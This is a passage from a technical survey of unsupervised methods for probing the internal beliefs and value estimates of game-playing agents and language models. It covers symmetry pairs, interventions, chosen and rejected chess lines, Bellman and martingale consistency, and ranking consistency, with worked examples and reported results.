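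Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, cover single edits directly and allow the factors to influence one another. Their pairs show a system before and after a random intervention, and the learner isn't told which variable the intervention targeted. They prove that the pairs determine both the variables and the causal relations between them, under these conditions:

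- every variable takes real-number values,
- each intervention targets at most one variable and sets it without regard to its usual causes,
- every variable is sometimes the target,
- all other sources of randomness stay the same,
- the observation determines the variables smoothly, as above.

A simulator suits these conditions better than video does, because it can repeat the same random numbers exactly.

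The result still doesn't determine what each variable represents. In Brehmer and colleagues' example of a row of dominoes, one model counts the stones from the front and records whether each is standing, while another counts from the back and records whether each has fallen. Both models fit the same pairs equally well. CCS has a similar ambiguity, since it can't determine which end of its output means "true", but here it is also unknown which variable is which.

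Requiring real-number values excludes yes-no facts, such as which side of the T-maze holds the reward. An example, derived here rather than taken from an experiment, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the reward is on the left in 70% of mazes, and the floor is red or blue. A program makes one edit at a time, choosing either a new side for the reward or a new floor colour by tossing a fair coin. Let "match" be 1 if the floor is red and the reward is on the left, or if the floor is blue and the reward is on the right. Can the pairs show whether the hidden variables are colour and side, or colour and match?

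These edits can't distinguish side from match. If the program edits the colour, match changes with it, which looks like an ordinary causal effect of colour on match. If the program sets the side by a fair coin, match also becomes a fair coin toss, independent of the colour, which looks like an intervention on match. A probe that read match would be right about the reward on red floors and wrong on blue ones, as in the earlier example of the coloured floor. The theorem excludes such mixtures for real-number variables, but not for the two-valued variables here.

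Brehmer and colleagues tested their method on images of a robot arm pressing a set of lights. It separated the variables almost perfectly when the lights varied continuously in brightness, scoring 0.97 out of 1, but had difficulty when they were simply on or off. It also became less reliable with more than about ten variables, and Brehmer and colleagues call the setting "currently far from practical". *Causal Triplet* (2023) uses before-and-after pairs from photorealistic simulations and real scenes, and presents the problem as an open challenge.

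Both methods learn a new representation from images, whereas a probe uses one that an agent already has. Applying the theorems to probing would mean treating the agent's activations as the observation. The activations would then have to determine every factor, but a trained policy may have discarded information about factors it doesn't need, such as the colour of the floor. Nobody seems to have proved a version of the theorems for that case.

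If the researcher knows which factor an edit changes, the pairs give more specific guarantees. According to *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), pairs in which only one known factor changes ensure that varying the corresponding learned coordinate changes only that factor, while pairs that share one known factor ensure that holding the coordinate fixed also holds the factor fixed. But knowing the factor amounts to having a label. A supervised probe is simpler for facts that the researcher can name, and for other facts the pairs may at best identify a coordinate whose meaning someone still has to work out.

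### Chosen and rejected lines of play

A planning agent produces its own comparisons. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and ranks one line of play above the others. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used these rankings in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* to look for chess concepts that people don't yet know.

They assume that AlphaZero chose a line because some concept was more present in it, and that the concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations. If $z_t^+$ is the list of activations $t$ moves into the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the list at the same depth in a rejected line, they look for

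$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimising it favours directions that use few activations. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, which gives more inequalities and leaves fewer possible directions. (As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality, so in practice one needs a further requirement, such as a minimum margin.)

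Satisfying the inequalities is weak evidence that a concept exists. The main layer Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations. If the search supplied a hundred inequalities and the differences between the lines were linearly independent, some direction would satisfy all of them, even if one swapped "chosen" and "rejected" at random. The same counting argument applies to linear probes in CCS. The real test is therefore whether a direction is useful in other positions.

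Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the directions. For each one, they collected positions in which it separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero to imitate the final version on some of these positions, then measured how often the two chose the same move on the rest. Training on a useful direction's positions should raise this agreement more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions. The next stage kept only those that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original directions.

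Four grandmasters then tested some of the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles over the three phases, which implies 12 or 16 per phase. The reported percentages fit the counts in brackets.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
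|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. Every player saw AlphaZero's lines, so we can't tell from the results whether they learned a particular concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style or this type of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

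Their examples show how hard it is to state what a direction means. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The grandmaster moved the bishop there directly. The pawn move weakens the black king, and in one continuation White can then give up the queen and still stand better. Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. This reasonably describes a style of play, but it isn't a claim about the position that could be true or false.

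### Separating what two lines share

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended this approach to Leela Chess Zero. Poupart's sparse autoencoder takes the activations for the current position together with those for a later position, which comes from either an optimal or a suboptimal line. It divides its units into common ones, $c$, and differentiating ones, $d$, and adds this term to the usual loss:

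$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \|c^+ - c^-\|_1 + \|d^+ \odot d^-\|_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means unit-by-unit multiplication. The first part is zero if the common units have the same values for both lines, and the second is zero if no differentiating unit is active for both lines.

Of the methods in this section that have been tried on agents, this loss is the closest to a CCS constraint, because swapping the two lines leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't use labels for which line is better. But it has the same weakness as CCS. Any unit that is active for at most one line in each pair satisfies the second part of the loss, whether the unit tracks a threat to the king or just the square a pawn is on. Poupart adds another term that does use the labels, which trains a probe on the differentiating units to tell optimal from suboptimal lines.

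The probe did not do this well. On new examples, its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, was 0.566 with the differentiating units and 0.537 with the common ones. (The paper's prose puts the common units ahead instead.) Random guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent. The common units are supposed to be the same for both lines, so the small gap suggests the method did not separate the two groups cleanly. Poupart shows units that seem to respond to the safety of pieces and to threats from a rook, but states that these examples were cherry-picked.

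### A belief or a mark of good play

Schut et al. and Poupart don't need people to label concepts, but both rely on the agent's search to label the preferred line in every pair. They are therefore likely to find an indicator of good play, at least by AlphaZero's or Leela's evaluation.

Comparing the chosen and rejected lines does not reliably find beliefs about the position, such as a network's representation that Black's rook defends a certain square. If this is true in both lines, the comparison cancels it out. If it is true only in the rejected line, the method may find it, but only because it goes with a worse result in that position, and in another position it might go with a better one. A general estimate of who is winning avoids this problem because it should usually be higher at the end of the chosen line. Schut and colleagues wanted plans that would help people play better, so this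 limitation is not a defect for their purpose, but it matters to an operator who wants to know what the agent believes.

Running CCS on the lines without the labels wouldn't solve this, because CCS needs a question with opposite answers for the two lines. "Does this line win?" has the same answer for both when both lines win. "Does the agent prefer this line?" has opposite answers, but they are already known from the search.

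A more recent study of Leela uses no pairs. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a version that plays at grandmaster level without search. Without using concept labels, they trained sparse replacements for the network's layers, including the attention layers that move information between squares. To interpret a unit, they looked at the squares where it was most active, proposed a description and wrote a rule to test it. For one unit, the description was that the network's own predicted value was above 0.8, on a scale where −0.8 counts as low. This was true 89.9% of the time when the unit was active, but the unit was active in only 41.6% of the cases that fitted the description.

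Some of the units are closer to beliefs about the board. In one position, White could give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues removed individual units to see how the probabilities changed. They found that the network used information about the squares defended by Black's rook when assessing the checkmate. They suggest that it underrated the move because it gave too much weight to defensive duties connected with White's pawn on g2. If they are right, they have found an inaccurate representation of the position that influences the choice of move, and they did so without using contrast pairs.

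Researchers need labels again when they have to say what a unit means. Lin and colleagues could check their descriptions because a program can calculate from the board which squares a rook defends. For a fact that can't be calculated from a rule, the same method would produce a unit but no way to confirm its description.

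## Consistency over time

Swapping a chess position or editing a maze usually links an input to only one or a few others. A sequence of states over time can link many more, because each state an agent passes through leads to the next and some quantities can change only in certain patterns. Researchers can get these links from recordings of ordinary episodes, without a symmetry or a simulator that can edit the world.

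### Three rules for successive states

The best-known rule concerns the value function, the total future reward an agent can expect from each state. If the agent always acts in the same way, its value function $V$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $r(s)$ is the expected reward for the step out of state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible next states. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the T-maze agent collects a reward of 1 on its final step, its last three states have the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

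Probabilities obey a similar rule. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so today's forecast must equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts:

$$p_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything observed up to } t\,\right]$$

Suppose the lamp in the T-maze flashes several times, and each flash independently shows the correct side 80% of the time. The forecast probability that the reward is on the left starts at 0.5. The first flash moves it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. From 0.8, another left flash has a probability of 0.68 and raises the forecast to 0.94, while a right flash has a probability of 0.32 and returns it to 0.5. The weighted average is again 0.8. A sequence in which each forecast equals the expected value of the next is a martingale, and this rule is the Bellman equation without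 rewards or discounting.

The simplest rule is conservation. A quantity stays fixed within an episode but varies between episodes:

$$f(s_{t+1}) = f(s_t), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(f) > 0 \text{ across episodes}$$

The side of the reward in the T-maze behaves this way, and so does the energy of an isolated physical system.

### Every feature is the value function of some reward

The Bellman equation excludes nothing if the reward is unknown. Take any feature $f$ of the state and define

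$$r(s) = f(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[f(s')]$$

Then $f$ solves the Bellman equation exactly. For example, let $f$ be the number of squares $d$ that the T-maze agent has walked, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The required reward is $d - 0.9(d+1) = 0.1d - 0.9$ per step. No designer would choose this reward, but a researcher who doesn't know the reward can't use the equation to reject $f$.

One might hope to reject it by requiring that the reward also explain what the agent does. An old theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, shows why this fails. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, report a proof by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999 that a certain kind of added reward never changes which policies are optimal. *Inverse RL* gives its form:

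$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, but in a task that ends, it must be 0 at the end. The best achievable value of each state falls by exactly $\Phi(s)$ (lecture slides, Brown University, 2024). One example is a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the end and no discounting.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
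| Original reward for leaving the square | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Potential $\Phi$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| New reward for leaving the square | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| New value | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

An agent that walks straight to the end behaves optimally under either reward. Since $\Phi$ is arbitrary, setting $\Phi = V - f$ makes the new value equal to $f$. So when an agent behaves optimally for one reward, almost any feature is the value function of another reward that explains the behaviour equally well. Skalse and colleagues treat this kind of ambiguity as a limit on recovering rewards from data that remains even with infinitely many demonstrations.

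Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner receiving the extra reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive it but starts with estimates raised by $\Phi$. For a broad class of policies, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. Their internal estimates still differ by $\Phi$, so a probe could in principle read something that behaviour can't reveal. But for the same reason, behaviour can't confirm that the probe read it correctly. (Shaping lowers the values of all the options in a state equally, so it leaves the differences between them intact.)

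If the researcher knows the reward in every state, the problem disappears, because with $\gamma < 1$ the equation has only one solution. But then they can also add up the rewards that followed each recorded state and use the totals as labels for an ordinary probe.

### A walk along five squares

The forecast rule does better because it fixes the reward at zero until the episode ends. Consider a row of five squares, A to E, with an exit at each end. At every step, a walker moves left or right with equal probability, until it leaves by one of the exits. If we number the left exit 0, the squares 1 to 5 and the right exit 6, the forecast rule becomes

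$$f(i) = \tfrac{1}{2} f(i-1) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(i+1), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 5$$

Each square must have the average value of its neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line, $f(i) = a + b\,i$. There were seven numbers to choose, and five equations leave two of them free. Setting the exits to 0 and 1 fixes the rest:

| | Left exit | A | B | C | D | E | Right exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
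| Chance of leaving by the right exit | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Chance of leaving by the left exit | 1 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Distance from the middle (violates the rule) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The distance from the middle fails at C, where it is 0 but the neighbouring squares average 1. If each exit must have the value 0 or 1, the only features left are the two forecasts in the table and the two constants. Pairing the squares by reflection would have left a separate free choice for every pair.

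Consistency over time also rules out some distortions that symmetry permits. The chess colour swap can't distinguish a value $v$ from its cube, because both change sign. If $v$ is 0.5 and will next be 0 or 1 with equal probability, $v$ satisfies the forecast rule, but $v^3$ doesn't, because it is 0.125 and its expected next value is 0.5. The forecast rule can distinguish them only where the future is uncertain. If every state has exactly one successor, $v$ and $v^3$ both stay constant until the end, so both satisfy the rule.

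The rule leaves open which event to forecast. With $K$ reachable endings, there are $2^K$ ways to assign 0 or 1 to each ending, and every assignment defines a forecast that obeys the rule. In chess, the endings include every possible final position. The probability that White wins obeys the rule, but so does the probability that the game ends with a queen on the board or that a knight makes the last move. These features are less arbitrary than a series of coin tosses because they are all genuine forecasts, but the rule gives no reason to prefer the one the operator wants.

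The rule removes so many labellings only if different episodes pass through the same states. The T-maze agent has a memory, so its input is the whole history. Two histories that have diverged never become identical again, and each can have its own ending. In the worst case, the rule leaves one free choice per episode. A linear probe may have less freedom, because a network can have nearly the same activations for histories that require the same behaviour.

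The confidence term from CCS works badly with this rule. A feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 can satisfy the rule only by never changing within an episode, because the direction of any change would be predictable from its current value. Pushing a forecast towards 0 and 1 therefore turns it into a conserved quantity. Rewarding variance between states rules out constants without this side effect.

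### Facts that stay fixed

Hänni proposes testing the conservation rule on a network trained to predict how a physical system evolves. A researcher would look for several uncorrelated features that each stay constant over time but vary between randomly chosen states of the world, then check whether they match quantities such as energy, momentum and charge. An advantage of this test is that physicists already know what the search should find.

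Hänni asks whether the search would recover these quantities or only linear combinations of them. The constraint can't distinguish the two, because if energy and momentum are both conserved, so are their sum, their product and the square of either. Requiring the features to be uncorrelated doesn't remove the ambiguity, for the same reason it failed for the rotated axes in the disentanglement example. At best, the search finds a subspace that contains the familiar quantities.

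In the T-maze, the reward's side, the floor colour and the length of the corridor are all conserved within an episode, and so is any arbitrary labelling of whole episodes. With 100 episodes of 50 steps each, requiring conservation cuts the number of two-valued labellings of the 5,000 states from $2^{5000}$ to $2^{100}$, one for each way of assigning the two values to the episodes. The rule does exclude position, elapsed time and distance walked, which are likely to be among the most salient features in a navigation policy, so it might work best as a filter before another method. Like the lamp pairs, it would not separate the agent's memory of the lamp from its plan to turn.

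### The best of the options considered

Hänni has another proposal for agents that may plan ahead. If an agent evaluates several options and takes the best, the value of its current situation should equal the highest value among them:

$$V(s) = \max_a V(s_a)$$

Here $s_a$ is the situation that option $a$ leads to, and the formula leaves out rewards along the way. Hänni suggests looking for this pattern in an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game where the agent has to reach a coin. Finding the pattern would help locate a search process inside the network, and perhaps redirect that process towards another goal.

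Unlike the CCS loss, this constraint distinguishes a feature from its negative. If two options have the values 0.2 and 0.7, the situation has the value 0.7. Reversing the signs gives the options values of −0.2 and −0.7 and the situation a value of −0.7. The best option is now −0.2, so the reversed feature violates the constraint. The constraint depends only on the order of the values, so squaring the original positive numbers would preserve the equality.

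Arbitrary features can still pass a test of consistency over time. One can assign any scores to the final situations and work backwards, giving each earlier situation the highest score reachable from it. For example, the height of the highest point on the map that the agent can still reach would pass, whether or not the agent cares about height.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of search if the researcher obtains the option values by running the network separately on each possible next state, because a network could have learned accurate values without comparing options. Better evidence would be features that hold the value of each option and the maximum of those values, all present while the network processes the current state. Finding these features requires knowing where the network stores each option, which is much of what the test was meant to discover.

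### Why sampled transitions favour features that barely change

The forecast rule refers to an average over possible next states, but a recording shows only the one that occurred. The obvious substitute is to penalise the squared difference between successive values. For a given state, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(s) - f(s'))^2\right] = \left(f(s) - \mathbb{E}[f(s')]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\left(f(s')\right)$$

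The first term measures violations of the rule. The second penalises a feature for changing unpredictably, which a correct forecast must do whenever new information arrives. On the five squares, the correct forecast has no violations but still incurs a penalty of $(1/6)^2$, or about 0.028, at every step, while a constant feature incurs none.

Fixing the exits at 0 and 1 rules out the constant solution but doesn't fully correct the bias. If every walk starts at C, the expected numbers of visits to A, B, C, D and E are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Minimising the total penalty over such walks gives the following values.

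| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Values with the lowest penalty | 0.326 | 0.435 | 0.500 | 0.565 | 0.674 |

The fitted values change little between squares the walker visits often and jump sharply near the exits, which it crosses only once. Their expected penalty per walk is 0.163, compared with 0.25 for the correct forecast. More recordings would not help, because these figures are already averages over infinitely many walks.

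Even with an added reward for variance between states, the forecast rule tends to find conserved quantities instead of forecasts when it is applied to sampled transitions. The floor colour in the T-maze, for example, varies between episodes but never changes within one, so it incurs no penalty, while a forecast that moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1 when the agent learns something incurs a penalty of 0.25 for that step.

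A simulator offers a remedy. The researcher can reload the same state and continue it twice with different random numbers, which gives two independent successors, $s'_1$ and $s'_2$. The expected value of

$$(f(s) - f(s'_1))\,(f(s) - f(s'_2))$$

is exactly the squared violation, with no variance term. A recording of an agent in the real world can't supply the second successor.

Networks trained to predict their own future activations can show an extreme form of this preference for constancy. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which one such training objective, used alone, made the representation collapse. The researchers in that earlier work prevented this by also training the network to identify the action that led from one state to the next. A similar term might help an unsupervised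 probe, but it would favour whatever the agent's actions affect, such as its position, over a fact like which side the lamp is on.

Zhang and colleagues fit linear probes to their networks' activations on nine Atari games to detect whether a reward occurred in a given state, using observed rewards as labels. Across training methods, the probes' accuracy correlated with how well agents built on the same representations later played. This result supports the idea that useful networks encode reward in a linearly readable form, but it is not evidence that temporal consistency could locate it.

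### Small inconsistencies and large errors

Even with known rewards and a fully predictable environment, a feature can nearly satisfy the Bellman equation and be far from the true value. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, distinguish the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the equation, from the value error, the distance from the true value. If $\Delta$ is the value error, then

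$$\text{Bellman error}(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta(s')]$$

Value errors in the same direction mostly cancel in the Bellman error. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and every estimate is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If the estimates are too high or too low by 1 at random, the value error is just as large but the average Bellman error is about 1. With this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Without discounting, a constant error cancels completely, which is why the random walk had a free number $a$.

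Missing data cause a separate problem. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and a dataset contains one transition from state 1 to state 2 but nothing after it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, values of 9 for state 1 and 10 for state 2 satisfy the equation exactly, since $9 = 0.9 \times 10$, and so do infinitely many other pairs.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether these problems arise in practice, using five simulated robots that move predictably. For each robot, they trained new networks to estimate the value of following an expert policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, and the other repeatedly fitted each state's value to a target computed from the network's own earlier estimates. The data came from the expert policy or from increasingly noisy versions of it. In the table below, Bellman errors are mean squares, and value errors are fractions of the average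 true value.

| Robot and data | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Iterative: Bellman error | Iterative: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest data | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, expert data | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisiest data | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest Humanoid data, the direct method's Bellman error was thousands of times smaller than the other method's, but its value error was about six times larger. Both methods were fairly accurate on the expert's own data, where Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among networks trained by the same method. A low Bellman error is therefore a usable training target on complete data but a poor way to choose between methods.

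The experiment trained flexible networks from scratch, whereas a linear probe on fixed activations has less freedom to overfit. But errors would cancel in the same way with a probe, because the cancellation doesn't depend on flexibility. A researcher who uses a temporal constraint should at least record whole episodes of the agent acting normally, including their endings, and should not treat a low loss as evidence that the probe has found the right feature.

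### Checking forecasts without answers

Recent work uses the forecast rule to test beliefs that a researcher can already read. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a weaker version of it to language models' reasoning, which requires only that the average change in belief be zero for every starting belief. This needs no correct answers. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to language-model agents by fitting

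$$b_{t+1} - b_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $b_t$ is the agent's belief at step $t$. Rational updating gives a slope $\beta_1$ of zero. A positive slope means that the agent becomes more entrenched in what it already believed, and a negative one means that it overreacts to evidence.

Measurement noise alone produces a negative slope, and this would also affect a probe. If the reading of $b_t$ is too high by chance, the following change will look too low. For example, if the true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, a perfectly rational agent would appear to have a slope of −0.2. The biochemical study addresses this by using the previous step's belief as an instrument, which means it uses only the variation in $b_t$ that the previous reading predicts. This works because the noise in that earlier reading is independent of the noise in the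 later ones.

The study also uses a test by Augenblick and Rabin that compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it resolves. For a yes-no question, the forecast rule implies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[p_t(1-p_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\right]$$

After the first flash of the unreliable lamp, the forecast moves by 0.3, so the left side is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. A feature that fluctuates without becoming more certain on average would fail this test.

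*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the rule to the successive predictions a language model makes as it generates its own answers. If the rule holds, the predictions settle towards a limit, which can serve as the model's final belief. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) states that no real forecaster can be expected to be exactly consistent, and proposes statistical tests for violations too large to attribute to noise.

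All four works start with a known belief and test whether it is coherent. For an agent without language, the same tests could screen features proposed by another method. A good score would not show that a feature is the intended forecast, because both a constant and an accurate forecast of a different event pass every test.

### Belief states in a network that reads no sentences

Searching for forecasts in trained networks assumes that the networks represent them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that they do. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a random process. These networks handle no language, since the symbols have no meaning, but they still only predict rather than act.

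The process moves between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal observer who knows how the process works can't see the hidden state but can assign a probability to each possibility. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state, $\eta$. If $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for emitting symbol $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

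$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. In the first experiment, these points form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief state for each input and used linear regression to predict it from the network's 64 last-layer activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from unrelated activations.

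A second process tested whether the network represents more than the next symbol. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol but differ about later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). This geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers, so a researcher who probes one layer at a time could miss a belief that the network represents.

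As with the Othello-GPT probes, the regression used known targets, so it doesn't show that a consistency constraint would find the belief states. A short derivation suggests how far such a constraint could get. Averaging the update over the possible symbols gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_{t+1}] = \eta_t\, T, \qquad T = \sum_x T^{(x)}$$

If the hidden state never changes, $T$ leaves $\eta$ unchanged and this is the forecast rule. Otherwise, a researcher could search for a few features whose expected next values are a fixed linear function of their current ones. But if $\eta$ satisfies such a rule, so does every invertible linear mixture of its coordinates, with a different matrix in place of $T$. The researcher might therefore recover the fractal stretched and rotated, without learning which corner of the triangle corresponds to which hidden state.

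Shai and colleagues acknowledge that their processes had only three to five hidden states, and that they did not test whether the networks use the representation to update beliefs. For a board game, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the network has activations, so the network could represent it only in compressed form. Unlike a network trained on prediction, a navigation policy needs to keep only the information that affects its actions.

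### A trial with Pong

In an informal experiment, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, including Hänni, trained a CCS-style probe on agents that play Pong and have no language. Each agent had one network that estimated value and another that chose actions. Each pair consisted of the two players' views of the same moment. The value must change sign between the two views, as in the chess colour swap. A second term in the loss ruled out a probe that always outputs 0.

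At the last layer of the value network, the probe found a direction that behaved like value. This is the easiest case, because that layer feeds directly into the value output. In the network that chose actions, the probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both quantities reverse when viewed from the other player's perspective, so they satisfy the constraint just as well. A probe trained with the value network's outputs as labels did find value in the action network, which suggests the information was present but less salient.

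Dumas and colleagues reported the experiment as a status update on unfinished work. They judged the probes from visualisations, computed no accuracy figures, and had not properly tested subtracting group means. Their agent was also a difficult test case because it rated most positions as even until the ball had passed a player, and it is hard to find a value that rarely changes with a method that favours salient features. Still, the result matches what the theory of symmetry pairs predicts, and it comes from an actual agent.

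The forecast rule would penalize both features the probe found. Anyone watching the ball approach the middle can predict that it will change sides. The penalty would be small if the probe compared only successive frames, since the ball crosses the middle in few of them. But the rule holds over any interval. If the ball takes 50 frames to cross the court and nobody misses, it will always be on the opposite side 50 frames later.

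Combining consistency over time with symmetry should constrain the probe more than using either alone. On the five squares, the forecast rule allows any value of the form $a + b\,i$. If the value must also change sign when left and right are exchanged, $a$ disappears and only $b$ remains, which sets the scale and the sign. A rally in Pong likewise ends with a point for one player or the other. But a network may also distinguish endings by details such as the height at which the ball passed, and some forecasts of those details could also change sign when the players are exchanged. Dumas and colleagues did not try this combination.

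In a comment on the post, they shared Klassert's notes on extending the method to single-player games, which have no opponent's view to supply the pairs. The notes propose a loss that combines the squared Bellman error on sampled transitions, a term that rewards variance, and a requirement that the agent's policy have a higher value than noisy versions of itself. Another commenter objected that using the true reward felt like "cheating". The objection applies to the Bellman term, which depends on reward labels, but not to the comparison with noisy policies, which the notes describe as completely unsupervised.

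## Consistency of rankings and preferences

The comparison with noisy policies in Klassert's notes constrains only order, requiring that one value be higher than another. Researchers have also adapted CCS to use constraints of this kind, though so far only in language models.

### From yes and no to a ranking

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, wanted to recover a model's ranking of items, such as countries by size, because asking the model directly often gave inconsistent rankings. Their simplest method keeps the CCS loss and changes the question to "Is Russia larger than Canada?", with "Yes" or "No" attached. A list of eight countries gives 28 pairs, so one list can be enough to train a probe. But the model must process each pair separately, and the answers may be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

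Their other methods process each item once, in a sentence such as "The size of Russia is", followed by a blank. The probe turns the activations at the blank into a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss compares the scores of different items. The margin version requires any two scores to be at least $m = 0.2$ apart, in either direction. Its loss simplifies to

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\left(0,\; m - |s_A - s_B|\right)$$

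The triplet version uses a third item, C, as a reference point. It requires C to be clearly closer to one of the other two items than to the other:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\left(0,\; m - \big|\,|s_C - s_A| - |s_C - s_B|\,\big|\right)$$

A further term stops C and the nearer item from getting the same score.

The ordinal version gives each item a row of outputs instead of a single score. For four items, the ideal rows are 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, so the columns add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The loss penalises other column totals, as well as outputs far from both 0 and 1.

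All three losses stay the same if two items exchange their scores or rows, so all 24 orders of four countries can achieve the same loss. This is the arbitrary-feature objection again. As with CCS, a linear probe on a large model can generally still produce any of these orders, so the one it finds must depend largely on salience. The prompt probably helps here, since the word "size" indicates which of a country's many properties matters.

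Stoehr and colleagues tested the methods on DeBERTa (100 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and MPT-7B (7 billion). Three of their six datasets required general knowledge, such as how to order adjectives from "small" to "microscopic". The other three relied on text in the prompt, such as product reviews that had to be ranked by how favourable they were. The probes did better than prompting on the two small models and at least as well on MPT-7B, where the gap was narrower. The triplet version did best on average. In a separate test, probes trained on some lists and applied to others performed nearly as well as supervised probes.

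These scores count a reversed ranking as correct. Under this rule, a random order of five reviews would get 66% of the pairs right on average, so the baseline for accuracy should be higher than 50%. The comparison with prompting is still fair if prompting is scored the same way.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) supports the finding with a PCA-based probe on pairwise comparisons. It reports that the probe agreed with human judgements more closely than calibrated prompting did across six datasets and four model families, except in one test with a very small model.

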